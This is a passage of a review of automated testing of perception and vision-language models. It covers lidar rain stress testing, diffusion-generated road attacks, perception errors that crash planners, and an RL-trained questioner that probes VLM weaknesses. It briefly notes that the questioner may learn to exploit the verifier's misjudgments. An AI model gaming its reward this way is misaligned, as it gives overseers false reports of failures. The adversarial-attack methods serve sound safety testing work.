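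Nearly every combination of pixel values is meaningless to a person, but a network gives an answer for all of them. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of an animal classifier that outputs the name of an animal, rather than an error message, when given a picture of a car. A search that rewards only wrong answers can therefore produce meaningless images.

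In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined three programs that generate tests for neural networks. On average 42% of the tests were invalid, and in the worst case all of them were. They judged validity by training a second model on the classifier's training data and rejecting images to which it gave a low probability. Riccio and Tonella compared two such automated checks with 220 human assessors and found that the checks matched the human verdict 78% of the time.

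Adaptive stress testing, which Julian and colleagues used on the small runway network, takes likelihood into account when searching for failures. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, adapted the method to lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and outputs a cloud of points.

Their first experiment shows how the weighting works. They picked one car in a recorded scene and assumed that each lidar point on it goes missing independently with probability $\theta = 0.1$. If $n$ of the $m$ points go missing, the likelihood is

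$$p = \theta^n(1-\theta)^{m-n}.$$

Each additional missing point divides the likelihood by nine, so the most likely failure is the one that removes the fewest points. The search found a failure that removed 15 points, all from the front of the car at the third time step. The detector then got the car's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. An ordinary adversarial attack removed 112 points, some at every step, and the detector never found the car. Under this model, the search's failure is about $9^{97}$, or more than $10^{92}$, times as likely as the attack's because it removes 97 fewer points.

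However, the most likely pattern is not a typical one. If the car returned 300 points, the model would remove about 30 on average, yet the single most likely pattern removes none. Removing about 30 is typical because an enormous number of patterns do so, even though each of them is less likely than the pattern that removes none.

### Rain on 123 recorded scenes

In the main experiment, Delecki and colleagues added simulated rain to scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving. They used the 123 clear-weather scenes in its validation set, each 20 seconds long.

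The tested system had three stages. PointPillars, a neural network, draws a box around each vehicle in the point cloud. AB3DMOT links the boxes over time into tracks, and CoverNet predicts where each tracked vehicle will go. LISA, a physics-based program, simulates rain at a given rate by removing some points at random, adding noise to the measured distances, and adding false reflections from raindrops. The search chose the rain rate and the random seed, which determines what happens to each point, and ran for up to 2,000 iterations per scene.

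Tracking failed if the system lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres. Prediction failed if all five of CoverNet's most confident predictions ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. Errors that also occurred without rain did not count.

The team compared the search with random sampling from the same rain model and with the adversarial attack, which removes the points most important for detection. To keep the attack's running time manageable, they limited it to points on other vehicles.

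| Method | Scenes with a failure | Points removed from the affected vehicle | Points moved or removed overall | Observations before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 69.1% | 8.1% | 0.11% | 5.8 |
| Random, 5–15 mm/h | 22.1% | 0.031% | 3.54% | 13.9 |
| Stress testing, 5–15 mm/h | 31.7% | 0.027% | 4.00% | 8.6 |
| Random, 20–40 mm/h | 25.1% | 0.047% | 3.94% | 12.2 |
| Stress testing, 20–40 mm/h | 51.2% | 0.041% | 4.10% | 7.5 |

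In heavy rain, stress testing found failures in about twice as many scenes as random sampling did. Stress testing took 90 minutes per scene, compared with 60 for random sampling, so random sampling could have run 50% more iterations in the same time.

Delecki and colleagues conclude that stress testing needs smaller disturbances than the baselines do to cause failures. Compared with the attack, this is true only on the affected vehicle. Over the whole point cloud, the rain changed nearly 40 times as many points as the attack did. A loss of 0.041% is about one point in 2,400, so a car that returned 300 points in each of eight sweeps would have lost one. Most of the rain's harm therefore probably came from noisy distances and false reflections, which the attack could not produce, and this difference is more informative than the number of points changed.

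All the failures in the table are tracking failures, because the system usually lost a vehicle before it could make a bad prediction. When the team counted only prediction failures in the lighter rain, stress testing found them in 29.3% of scenes and random sampling in 21.9%. The attack ranked first in the table but found no prediction failures, because the system predicts no path for a vehicle it never detects.

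In one prediction failure, a car next to the recording vehicle at a traffic light pulled away straight ahead, but in the simulated rain it seemed to turn right, across the recording vehicle's path. A self-driving car might brake hard in response, but the experiment replayed recordings without a planner, so it doesn't show whether that would happen.

Delecki and colleagues report likelihoods only for the prediction failures, in a histogram where the failures found by stress testing are generally more likely than those found by random sampling. This may be partly because stress testing reached a prediction failure after 9.5 observations on average, compared with 16.5 for random sampling, and a longer sequence multiplies more probabilities together. The likelihood also covers only how the rain affects the lidar points at a given rain rate. They mention no penalty for the rain rate itself, although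 40 mm/h is much rarer than 5 mm/h.

A search for the most likely failure also tends to keep returning similar failures. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues measured this in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), using simulated control problems that included a lunar lander that misses its pad because of noise in its position and angle readings. Collecting 1,000 of the lander's failures by random simulation took two billion runs. After training, adaptive stress testing made the lander fail in 91% of runs, but those failures came close to only 3% of the 1,000 random ones. A method trained to generate varied failures came close to 88% of them, although only 67% of its runs failed. A tester who fixes the most likely failure should therefore expect others to remain.

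### Shadows from an image generator

LISA can calculate the likelihood of a rain disturbance, but no comparable formula exists for a shadow across a road. An image generator trained on real driving can serve as a substitute because it has learned what roads usually look like. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a search called MIRAGE. The search targets MapTR, a network that maps lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings from six cameras around a car.

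The generator is a diffusion model, which produces images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. MIRAGE first compresses each photograph into a list of numbers $z_0$. It adds a small change $\delta$ and some noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,(z_0 + \delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. The generator then removes the noise in the last six of its 20 steps, with the true road layout as a second input so that the road keeps its shape. MapTR draws a map from the new images, and the search follows the gradient of its error back to $\delta$. It repeats this 30 times with the same noise and never lets a number in $\delta$ exceed 0.5. The search can also use CLIP to push the images towards a description such as "a wet road surface" and away from "distorted cars, warped buildings,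 unnatural sky".

Wang and colleagues ran two kinds of search, each on 100 nuScenes scenes, one to make MapTR miss real boundaries and the other to make it output false ones. They passed the resulting maps to a simple route planner. The table compares MIRAGE with a pixel attack and with adversarial patches at the roadside.

| Method | Boundary detections lost | Planned paths that leave the road | Planned paths with a higher cost | False-boundary search: change in detections per scene |
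|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 57.7% | 52% | 96% | +1.88 |
| Pixel attack | 72.0% | 55% | 95% | −1.82 |
| Roadside patches | 19.2% | 39% | 95% | −0.06 |

The first three columns of results come from the search for missed boundaries. The paper's abstract reports that MIRAGE corrupts 96% of planned trajectories, but this figure counts every trajectory for which the planner's cost rose, however slightly. The patches did almost as well by that measure, although they removed only a third as many boundaries. The share of paths that leave the road is a better guide to harm, and the pixel attack scored slightly higher on it.

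MIRAGE's main advantage in removing boundaries is that its effects are harder to undo. A light blurring filter restored 80.7% of the detections lost to the pixel attack but only 35.7% of those lost to MIRAGE. MIRAGE was also the only method that added boundaries. It did so without a text description, and steering the search towards particular conditions raised the gain to 2.10 boundaries per scene for shadows and 2.15 for wet roads.

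MapTR may be missing some boundaries because the generator has redrawn the photograph, rather than because of the search. In a small test on three scenes, limiting the changes to 0.08 instead of 0.5 lowered the share of detections lost only from 54.5% to 45.5%. A run with $\delta$ fixed at zero would show how many boundaries MapTR misses because of the redrawing alone.

### Two vision-language models as judges of realism

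To check whether the images look real, Wang and colleagues had two small vision-language models, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, rate whether a driver might plausibly encounter each scene. The models rated 79.9% and 84.4% of MIRAGE's images as plausible, respectively, compared with 96.5% and 98.5% of the unmodified photographs. The figures were 52% and 28% for the pixel attack's images and under 9% for images with patches.

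The judges ranked the methods in the same order but often disagreed about individual images. Their agreement was only 0.12 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues note that this statistic is low whenever both judges accept almost every image. That doesn't explain the low agreement on the pixel attack, where the acceptance rates were far from 100%. On MIRAGE's images, two judges answering independently with the same acceptance rates would agree 71% of the time, and a score of 0.18 raises that only to about 76%. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the ranking than for the judgment of any one image.

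Both judges also rejected an unmodified photograph because it showed the word "SLOW" on the road. A filter like this would discard real but unusual scenes along with fake ones.

The larger gap is that nobody checked where people would see boundaries in MIRAGE's images. Wang and colleagues suggest that MIRAGE succeeds at adding boundaries because the generator can draw features that look like them. If a person would also take such a feature for a kerb, MapTR's prediction is right for the new image and the original label is wrong. Human annotators could settle this by marking the boundaries in the generated images without seeing the originals.

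### The same errors on unmodified photographs

Wang and colleagues also looked for similar failures in real images. MapTR missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unmodified nuScenes samples, but most of these errors were too small to affect a planner. The team therefore took the 50 worst samples from each of three groups: those where the errors were mostly missed elements, those where they were mostly false elements, and those with a mixture. The planner left the road in 24% of the first group and 28% of the mixed group.

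The paper describes these rates as similar in magnitude to MIRAGE's. But MIRAGE's 52% comes from randomly chosen scenes, while the natural rates come from the worst samples in a collection 40 times as large. The two natural rates amount to 26 samples, or 0.4% of the 6,008. The true rate could be higher, since the planner ran on only 150 samples, but nothing here suggests it is close to 24%. The paper also gives two definitions of leaving the road, one based on MapTR's own map of the original image and one on the true road area. Only the second makes sense for unmodified images, so the natural rates and MIRAGE's may not measure the same thing.

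The comparison shows that MapTR can fail badly without any manipulation, but not that shadows or wet roads caused those failures. In the runway simulator, Fremont and colleagues could test such an explanation by switching shadows off. That test isn't possible with real photographs, but the comparison could have included a check of whether strong shadows were more common among the worst samples than among the rest.

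Their own footage has the same limitation. They recorded about 20 minutes of driving with a 360-degree camera on the roof of a Tesla and ran MapTR on two frames per second, or roughly 2,400 frames. They hand-picked frames with clear errors, including some near strong shadows, and gave no failure rate. The camera also differed from those in nuScenes, and that difference alone could have caused errors.

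In a final test, the team copied MIRAGE's patterns in chalk onto a closed road. With one pattern, MapTR no longer detected the central divider. With the other, it falsely detected a pedestrian crossing and a fragment of a boundary. The test covered only one stretch of road. The team also did not try other chalk marks of the same size, so the particular pattern may not have mattered.

### Accurate perception that still causes a crash

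A perception system can also cause a collision while scoring extremely well. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for such cases in CARLA. They left out the camera and lidar data and altered the list of detected vehicles directly. The planner received this list after a tracker had smoothed it. Each altered list had to make the car collide and also earn the highest possible nuScenes detection score,

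$$\text{NDS} = \tfrac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1, e_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here mAP measures how well the detector finds vehicles without false alarms, and $e_1$ to $e_5$ are average errors in properties such as position, size and heading. A perfect detector scores 1.

In one scenario, the car turns left at a T-junction across oncoming traffic. The search first hides each of the other vehicles for the entire run to find which disappearances cause a collision. For each of those vehicles, it then shortens the gap in detection by repeated halving to find the shortest one that still causes a collision. The result for the left turn was 48 missed detections and 330 correct ones, with a score of 0.93.

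A random search then refines the result. It restores some of the missed detections, shifts or turns their boxes slightly, and keeps the change if the score rises and the car still crashes. The search ended with one missed detection out of 390, an average position error of 6 centimetres and a score of 0.98, and the car still crashed.

This failure barely lowers the score because the score averages over every vehicle and every moment. The search concentrated the errors at moments when the car was close to the vehicle it would hit, and left the data for other vehicles mostly unchanged. Across five scenarios, most of the collisions occurred with scores above the 99th percentile of those that BEVFusion, a real detector, achieved on nuScenes. The comparison somewhat favors the altered lists, because the tracker received the true values for other properties, such as speed, which a real detector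 has to estimate.

The type of error also depended on what the search maximised. Sadeghi and colleagues tried the ordinary score, a version of it that penalises long gaps in a vehicle's track, and the likelihood of the errors under a statistical model of BEVFusion.

| What the search maximised | Left turn | Following a car in the same lane |
|---|---|---|
| Detection score | 1 missed detection, 6 cm average error | 148 missed, 6 cm |
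| Score with penalty for long gaps | 1 missed, 12 cm | 63 missed, 55 cm |
| Likelihood | 47 missed, under 1 cm | 145 missed, under 1 cm |

Every cell describes a collision with the same planner in that scenario. Neither search would have revealed both problems on its own. An engineer who saw only the likelihood row would work on vehicles that disappear for a while, and one who saw only the left-turn result for the detection score would work on small position errors.

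### Likely errors and probable failures

The collisions also ranked between the 95th and 99th percentiles for likelihood, yet none had appeared when the team tested the system on 100 random samples of errors per scenario. The two results are compatible. The chance of a failure is the likelihood added up over the whole failure region $F$,

$$P(\text{failure}) = \int_F p(e)\,de,$$

so a very small region contributes little even if the likelihood inside it is high. When Sadeghi and colleagues made random changes to the errors they had found, the collisions quickly became less common, which suggests that the regions are small. They could not calculate the total over all such regions. The 100 samples don't settle the matter either, since a collision that occurs once in 1,000 runs would have a 90% chance of not appearing.

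Ranking failures by likelihood also ignores how bad they are. Suppose drizzle causes needless braking on one trip in 1,000 and hail causes a crash on one in a million. A search for the most likely failure would find the drizzle. But if a crash does 10,000 times as much harm as needless braking, hail causes ten times as much expected harm. The tester can correct this by counting only crashes as failures, as long as the weather model includes hail.

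An error that the model cannot represent is harder to deal with, because no search over the model will find it. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) point out that some error models, including that of Sadeghi and colleagues, do not explicitly cover false positives, such as a duplicate detection of a real car. They trained a generator on the output of real detectors, including these false positives, and searched it for errors that make a planner plan a path into another vehicle. They limited how far the errors could depart from the most typical ones.

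With the real output of the detector BEVFormer, the planned path led to a collision in 3.20% of scenes. The search raised this to 4.47% when it could move each of the generator's internal numbers by up to one standard deviation, 5.27% with two and 6.20% with three. A tester who stopped at one standard deviation would have missed most of the additional collisions. Even at three, the errors that caused collisions were no larger overall than those the real detector makes. These results are a reason to repeat a search with several limits and to use likelihood to rank the failures it finds rather than discard them.

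Widening the limit doesn't help with events missing from the training data. Zendel and colleagues, for example, found no examples of a cracked lens in the datasets they searched. A generator trained on similar recordings would probably never produce one, and MIRAGE's low noise setting keeps its images close to the original scene. To test a model's response to a cracked lens, an engineer has to add the crack deliberately, and a search can then vary its position and length.

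## Vision-language models: learned questioners and hand-written tests

In a rotation or lidar test, the model produces the same kind of output every time, such as a label or a set of boxes. A vision-language model answers whatever a user types about an image, so the question is also part of the input. A tester can divide a range of angles into steps, but questions like "How many forks are on the table?" and "Is the left handle cracked?" don't lie on a scale that can be divided this way. Changing one word can make a question much harder or impossible to answer.

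Correct answers are also harder to obtain. A simulator can provide a car's position in any scene, but not the answer to a question that nobody anticipated, so a person or another model has to judge from the image. Sorokin and Friedl avoided this problem in their car-cabin tests by asking only about settings that their renderer controlled. This works for questions about seat belts but excludes nearly everything else a user might ask.

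### Hand-written tests at release and now

The usual solution is for people to write the question and the answer together. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) does this for a test set called MMVP, after an automatic search for images. Many vision-language models read images through CLIP, which turns each image into a list of numbers. If two images get nearly the same list, the language model has little information to distinguish them. The researchers therefore looked for pairs of images for which CLIP produces similar lists but DINOv2 produces very different ones. They inspected each pair for a visible difference and wrote questions about it. A model scores only if it is right on both images, so it gets no credit for giving the same answer twice. All the models they tested, including GPT-4V, struggled.

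BLINK (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turns 14 classic computer vision tasks into multiple-choice questions, 3,807 in all according to the LLM Stats leaderboard *BLINK*. The tasks include judging depth, finding the same point in two images, and telling real photographs from AI-generated ones (*Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, 2024). At release, GPT-4V scored 51.26% and Gemini 45.72%, while guessing would give about 38%.

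A third set, BlindTest, uses drawings. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, asked models whether two circles overlap, how often two lines cross, and five similar questions. Four leading models averaged 58.07% accuracy. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the output of the models' vision components and found that it contained enough information to solve the tasks. The language models had failed to turn that information into correct answers, so an engineer can look for the fault there.

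Scores on BLINK have since risen a lot. In January 2026, Wizwand's *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)* listed Gemini 3 Pro at 87.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 73.7% and GPT-5 at 66.5%. If a model guesses at random whenever it can't work out the answer, GPT-4V's score implies that it could work out about 21% of the answers, and Gemini 3 Pro's about 80%. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

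Newer tests are harder. No frontier model exceeded 60% on PerceptionBench, which Moonshot AI released in August 2026, according to Renascence's *PerceptionBench Reveals AI Models Still Struggle to 'See' Images* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly came first. The Decoder reports that most frontier models scored below the average three-year-old on BabyVision, a set of 388 tasks such as following a line through a maze. On Surge AI's test of professional chart reading, Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. There is little reason to publish a new test set unless current models do badly on it, so these low scores don't mean that progress has stopped. They do show that a high score on one hand-written set doesn't reliably predict a high score on the next.

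### A questioner trained on the model's mistakes

Hand-written tests take a lot of work, and every model gets the same questions. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained a model to write the questions instead. This questioner, the only part of the system that learns, looks at a photograph and writes questions about it. The target model answers them, and a verifier judges both the questions and the answers.

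The verifier, Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, counts a question as valid if it is grammatical, stands alone without combining several questions, can't be answered without the image, and has one unambiguous answer. It then looks at the image and decides whether the target answered correctly. In each case it reasons in text before giving a verdict. The reward for a question is

$$R = \lambda_s\,(\delta_{\text{emb}} + \delta_{\text{freq}})\,V\,(1-C) \;-\; \lambda_p\,(1-V),$$

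where $V$ is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, $C$ is 1 if the target answered correctly, and the two $\lambda$ values set the scale. A question therefore earns a positive reward only if it is valid and the target gets it wrong. An invalid question costs a penalty.

The two $\delta$ terms reward variety. The first, $\delta_{\text{emb}}$, is high when the question differs in meaning from those the target has already failed on the same image. The second depends on the question's first two words:

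$$\delta_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{1+\text{number of earlier questions with the same opening}}.$$

After nine questions beginning "How many", a tenth earns only 0.1 from this term. The reward for a known weakness keeps shrinking, which pushes the questioner towards new ones. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same image and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

Jain and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and scored the results with a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash. In the table, both the questioner and the target are Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

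| Questioner | Valid questions | Valid questions answered wrongly | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 109 |
| Trained on existing test sets | 83.9% | 37.0% | 99 |
| Retrained on its own successes | 88.4% | 38.4% | 103 |
| Prompted to follow up on the target's answers | 76.6% | 39.9% | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 126 |
| Existing test sets, then reinforcement learning | 86.7% | 50.7% | 109 |

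The failure rate alone is a bad way to choose between questioners. When Jain and colleagues removed both variety terms from the reward, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, the highest in the study, but the questioner relied on a few templates, such as "How many", that repeatedly exploited the same one or two weaknesses.

### What the failure categories show

A model listed the skills that each valid question requires, and software grouped the thousands of listed skills into named skills. The last column of the table counts the named skills across all valid questions, including those that the target answered correctly, so it measures how widely the questioner asked. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the difference between 126 and 109 as 16% more failures. The count also rises with the number of questions written per image, from 78 with one question to 126 with two and 137 with four.

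The failure rates per skill are more useful. With the larger questioner, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the failure rate on questions about logos was 59.0% for the 3B target, 59.5% for the 7B target and 55.1% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Traffic signs were about as hard. Other weaknesses mostly disappeared in the newest target. With the smaller questioner, its failure rate on spotting fine differences was 12.2%, compared with 58.2% for the 3B target.

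These failure rates depend on the questioner as well as the target. Qwen3-VL-8B failed 23.5% of the 3B questioner's questions about user interfaces but 50.0% of the 7B questioner's. A typical question also requires about three skills, and a wrong answer counts against all of them. For example, a model may fail a question about the logo on the mug behind the laptop because it identified the wrong mug.

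### Would people have missed these failures?

Jain and colleagues argue that human bias limits hand-written tests, because people notice the prominent objects in a picture and overlook details. As evidence, they list 11 skills that only questioners trained by reinforcement learning covered. But they compared these questioners with other automatic questioners, not with questions written by people.

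Only some items on the list resemble tasks in the hand-written sets. Spotting damage, checking whether parts are attached, and tracing how connectors join have no obvious counterpart in BLINK or BlindTest. Pattern matching resembles BLINK's jigsaw and similarity tasks. BLINK has no reading task, but other test sets already covered reading. Jain and colleagues trained one of their baselines on existing test sets that include collections about text in images and about charts.

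The learned questioner also has gaps. It sees one unmarked photograph at a time, so however long it trains this way, it can't generate questions about which point in a second image matches a point in the first. *The Cost of Language* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the three targets, scored 32.6% on BLINK's visual correspondence task and 17.7% on functional correspondence. The second score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four letters, so part of the problem may be the answer format.

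The list of exclusive skills isn't very stable either. It includes user-interface recognition as a skill the trained questioner missed, but another table in the paper shows a 56.6% failure rate on such questions from the same questioner to the same target. The paper drops skills with 20 or fewer questions, which may explain the difference.

A fair test of the claim would give people the same 1,000 photographs, the target's answers and the same number of questions. Without that test, the study shows only that a trained questioner finds more than an untrained one. The collapse into counting questions also shows that a machine's search can be narrow. People corrected this by rewarding varied openings, much as guide words push human experts beyond what first comes to mind.

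### How often the judge is wrong

Jain and colleagues checked the Gemini judge against five paid annotators per example. The annotators and Gemini agreed on 80% of 2,000 judgments about whether a question was valid and on 75% of 1,200 judgments about whether an answer was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement, but disagreeing on a quarter of the answers is a lot when the best two methods without reinforcement learning differ by less than two percentage points.

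Suppose the annotators are always right and Gemini errs at random on 25% of answers. A reported failure rate of 47.6% would then mean a true rate of about 45%, and 29% of the reported failures would be correct answers. For the untrained questioner, the reported 32.2% would mean a true rate of 14%, and two-thirds of the reported failures would be correct answers. Random errors would therefore make the benefit of reinforcement learning look smaller than it is.

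Errors that become more common on difficult questions would do the opposite. The questioner is rewarded when the verifier marks an answer wrong, even if the answer is right, so training can favour questions that the verifier misjudges. Guo found a similar effect in ImageNet, where filtering for images that models get wrong also collects bad labels. Using Gemini for the final scores removes mistakes peculiar to the Qwen verifier, but not those that both judges make, such as misreading the same tiny label. Jain and colleagues say that their human study confirms the gains. This holds only if the judge is about as accurate on the trained questioner's questions as on the easier ones.

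One of the paper's examples shows how this could go wrong. The question asks for the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A photograph doesn't show which way is north, so "south-west" might mean lower left in the picture or a real direction on the ground. The question also combines several conditions, although the validity rules call for non-compositional questions. A wrong answer may therefore be due to the wording as much as to the model's vision.

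An engineer can still use a judge like this to find candidate failures. If roughly 30% of the reported failures are false, reviewing 100 of them will leave about 70 real ones, and the review is much faster than writing 70 hard questions from scratch. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a published comparison of two models with similar scores.

### Changing the image, the wording or both

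Another way to test these models is to keep a question whose answer is known and damage the input. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) does this with a system called MoST. The model has to draw boxes around named objects, so existing labels supply the correct answer.

MoST can change the image in 12 ways, including blur, fog, snow and compression. It can change the text in eight, including typing errors, synonyms, garbled extra text, and words that sound alike ("ella font" for "elephant"). Each change has a strength from 0 to 1, so the search space has 20 axes. A grid with five levels on each axis would need about 95 trillion tests per image, so MoST uses a genetic algorithm instead, with 50 candidates per generation and at most 100 further generations. The algorithm favours candidates that make the model's boxes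 less accurate while changing the image and the prompt as little as possible. The strengths can add up to at most 1, which prevents the algorithm from succeeding just by destroying the input.

The researchers tested four open models, using only images on which the unmodified model had done reasonably well. The table gives the percentage of those images for which the search produced badly placed boxes, no boxes or unreadable output.

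| Model | One object: image changed | Text changed | Both | Several kinds of object: image changed | Text changed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 6 | 94 | 93 | 23 | 39 | 49 |
| Kimi-VL | 85 | 92 | 92 | 80 | 96 | 92 |
| InternVL3.5 | 78 | 91 | 97 | 77 | 81 | 85 |
| Nemotron 3 | 21 | 100 | 84 | 32 | 49 | 44 |

On single objects, changes to the wording defeat Qwen3-VL almost every time, but a tester who changed only the images would have called it robust. Kimi-VL's high failure rates have a different cause. On single objects, its failure rate under combined changes falls from 92% to 8% without the unreadable output, so the search mostly broke its formatting, which a developer would fix differently from poor vision.

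Changing both the image and the text was about as effective as changing the text alone, but it needed significantly smaller text edits in 12 of 16 combinations of model and scene type. The only statistically significant difference in success rates was for Nemotron 3 on single objects, where the combined search succeeded 84% of the time and the text-only search 100%. A combined search can leave the image unchanged, so a perfect one would never do worse than a text-only search. The algorithm therefore missed failures that it could have found.

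MoST also ran on driving images, but the models failed on most of them before any change. Judging by the published fractions, only 6 images were usable for InternVL3.5 and 10 for Qwen3-VL, so the success rates of up to 100% on these images are weak evidence.

### Whether people can still answer

Weissl and colleagues checked whether the altered inputs still made sense by showing 144 of them to paid annotators, who could draw the boxes or reject the task as unclear. The annotators accepted 75.9% of the tasks made for Kimi-VL, 70.6% for InternVL3.5, 63.3% for Qwen3-VL and 60.2% for Nemotron 3. They rejected 21.6% of Qwen3-VL's tasks because of the prompt, about twice the share they rejected because of the image. Some of that model's apparent weakness to wording therefore comes from prompts that people couldn't follow either.

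The annotators also disagreed about which tasks were unclear. Their agreement score was only 0.2, which means two annotators gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. If each had accepted tasks at random at the average rate, they would have agreed 56% of the time. The study therefore shows roughly how many inputs stayed answerable, but provides little evidence about which ones did.

On the tasks they accepted, people drew much more accurate boxes than the models. Their average overlap with the correct boxes was 0.47 to 0.54, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the models. The gap remained when every rejected task counted as zero overlap. This supports the view that many failures are due to the models. But the search chose these inputs because the models did badly on them, so the comparison favours people. Human overlap of about 0.5 is also low, roughly the minimum that a model had to reach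 on an unmodified image to enter the test. Having the annotators draw boxes on the unmodified images too would show how much of the loss came from the alterations and how much from careless drawing.

### When guided search pays

MoST's experiments do not include a comparison with random search, but its running times suggest that random search would sometimes have been enough. On scenes with several kinds of object, the text-only search on Nemotron 3 always stopped after exactly 50 tests in the runs that ended with readable boxes. Those 50 tests are the first generation, which the algorithm draws at random, so the search ended before any learning took place. By contrast, the image-only search on Qwen3-VL used about 4,500 of its 5,050 permitted tests on single objects and still seldom succeeded.

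Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared guided and random search directly in *Where World Models Break*. They tested world models, which predict what a robot or a game will do next after given actions. A badly wrong prediction may lead a planner that relies on it to choose a bad action. In the main task, PushT, a simulated robot pushes a block towards a goal. The tester chooses starting positions for the robot and the block and a position for the goal, six coordinates in all. Allowing five values for each coordinate and excluding positions that are too close together leaves 12,016 possible tests.

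The BasinLens method chooses tests partly with a statistical model of the results so far, as Dreossi and colleagues proposed for car detectors. It also proposes tests that change one coordinate in each of the four worst cases found so far. With 64 tests per run, BasinLens found an error above a fixed threshold in 54.7% of runs, the statistical model alone in 40.6%, and random search in 10.9%. The difference between the first two could be due to chance ($p = 0.061$). With 16 or 32 tests, the statistical model alone did slightly better than BasinLens.

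By the formula for random tests, a 10.9% chance of success in 64 draws means that about 0.18% of the inputs, or some 22 of the 12,016, exceed the threshold. Random search would need roughly 440 draws to match BasinLens, so guidance reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of about seven.

On a smaller grid of 431 inputs, standard BasinLens lost its advantage over random search. The goal was to find one of the worst 5%, again about 22 inputs. With 32 tests, random search succeeded in 82.8% of runs and standard BasinLens in 80.3%. Two variants, one of which models how pairs of coordinates interact, reached 96%. In four small studies of Atari games, random search or a statistical model did best.

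Shi and colleagues conclude that structured search helps most when the inputs combine interacting quantities of different kinds, and that standard methods remain competitive in simple spaces. They call this an observation because the models, tasks and error measures all changed together. The rarity of the targets also explains part of the difference. With 22 targets among 431 inputs, guidance could improve little on random search, whereas 22 among 12,016 are hard to find by chance. Guidance can also mislead the search, which is why ten random draws beat 200 gradient steps on image rotations.

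A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores will keep some that are high only by chance, so Shi and colleagues retested the inputs they found, using new random seeds. On one grid, the 24 inputs they could fully retest had an average error of 1.311, compared with 1.186 for the default starting position, so the weakness was real but modest. On another, the immediate neighbours of the worst inputs averaged 1.252, compared with 0.546 for the neighbours of random inputs, which suggests a region of failures rather than isolated ones. A learned questioner's results would also be worth checking, by asking the target each failed question again in slightly different words and using a second judge.

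### Independent noise on CLIP

An experiment with CLIP seems to favour random testing outright. In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added noise to 300 images and recorded how often CLIP chose the wrong label out of ten. They compared three rules for choosing the next noise pattern: change the last one slightly, change it moderately, or draw a new one independently. Independent draws performed best.

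The result depends on what "best" means. The measure is

$$D = |\hat p - \pi|,$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of tests that failed and $\pi$ is the failure rate over all permitted noise patterns, which was 6.7% when each pixel value could move by up to 8 of 255 levels. A low $D$ means that the tests give an accurate estimate of the overall failure rate. Independent draws are well suited to this because each one is a fresh sample. With slight changes, the process takes about 39 steps to forget where it started, so neighbouring tests largely repeat each other.

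At that noise level, $D$ was 0.0045 for slight changes, 0.0012 for moderate ones and 0.0001 for independent draws. Each value is smaller than its standard error, so the theory supports the ranking better than the measurements do.

A search doesn't score better on this measure just by finding more failures. One that made CLIP fail every time would have a $D$ of 0.933 and come last, although a tester looking for failures would want that result. None of the three rules uses CLIP's answers to steer towards failures, so the experiment can't show whether guidance helps. Xu and colleagues say they included independent draws as a calibration point and don't claim that uniform sampling is the best search strategy. The 6.7% failure rate is also for uniform noise, which real cameras don't produce.

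$D$ also does not distinguish new failures from repeated ones. Xu and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a program has a finite number of bugs and the rate of new discoveries per test therefore always falls towards zero. The distinction can matter a lot in ordinary software. In their 12-hour tests of the encryption library OpenSSL, a tool called MOpt triggered bugs about 20,300 times per run but found only one distinct bug in each run. Another tool, Honggfuzz, triggered bugs only about 1,070 times per run but found 1.4 distinct bugs on average.

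## Robotaxi failures found on the road

Some failures first appear after a vehicle enters service. In the United States, robotaxi companies report safety defects as recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, even when the repair is an over-the-air software update. A recall covers every vehicle that runs the software, so a recall of 3,871 vehicles may result from mistakes by a dozen of them.

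The recall reports give dates, events and repairs but no sensor recordings. Readers have to work out from a few sentences whether a car failed in perception, prediction (estimating what other road users will do), planning (choosing its own path and speed) or mapping (its stored information about the road).

### Smoke that hid a fire scene

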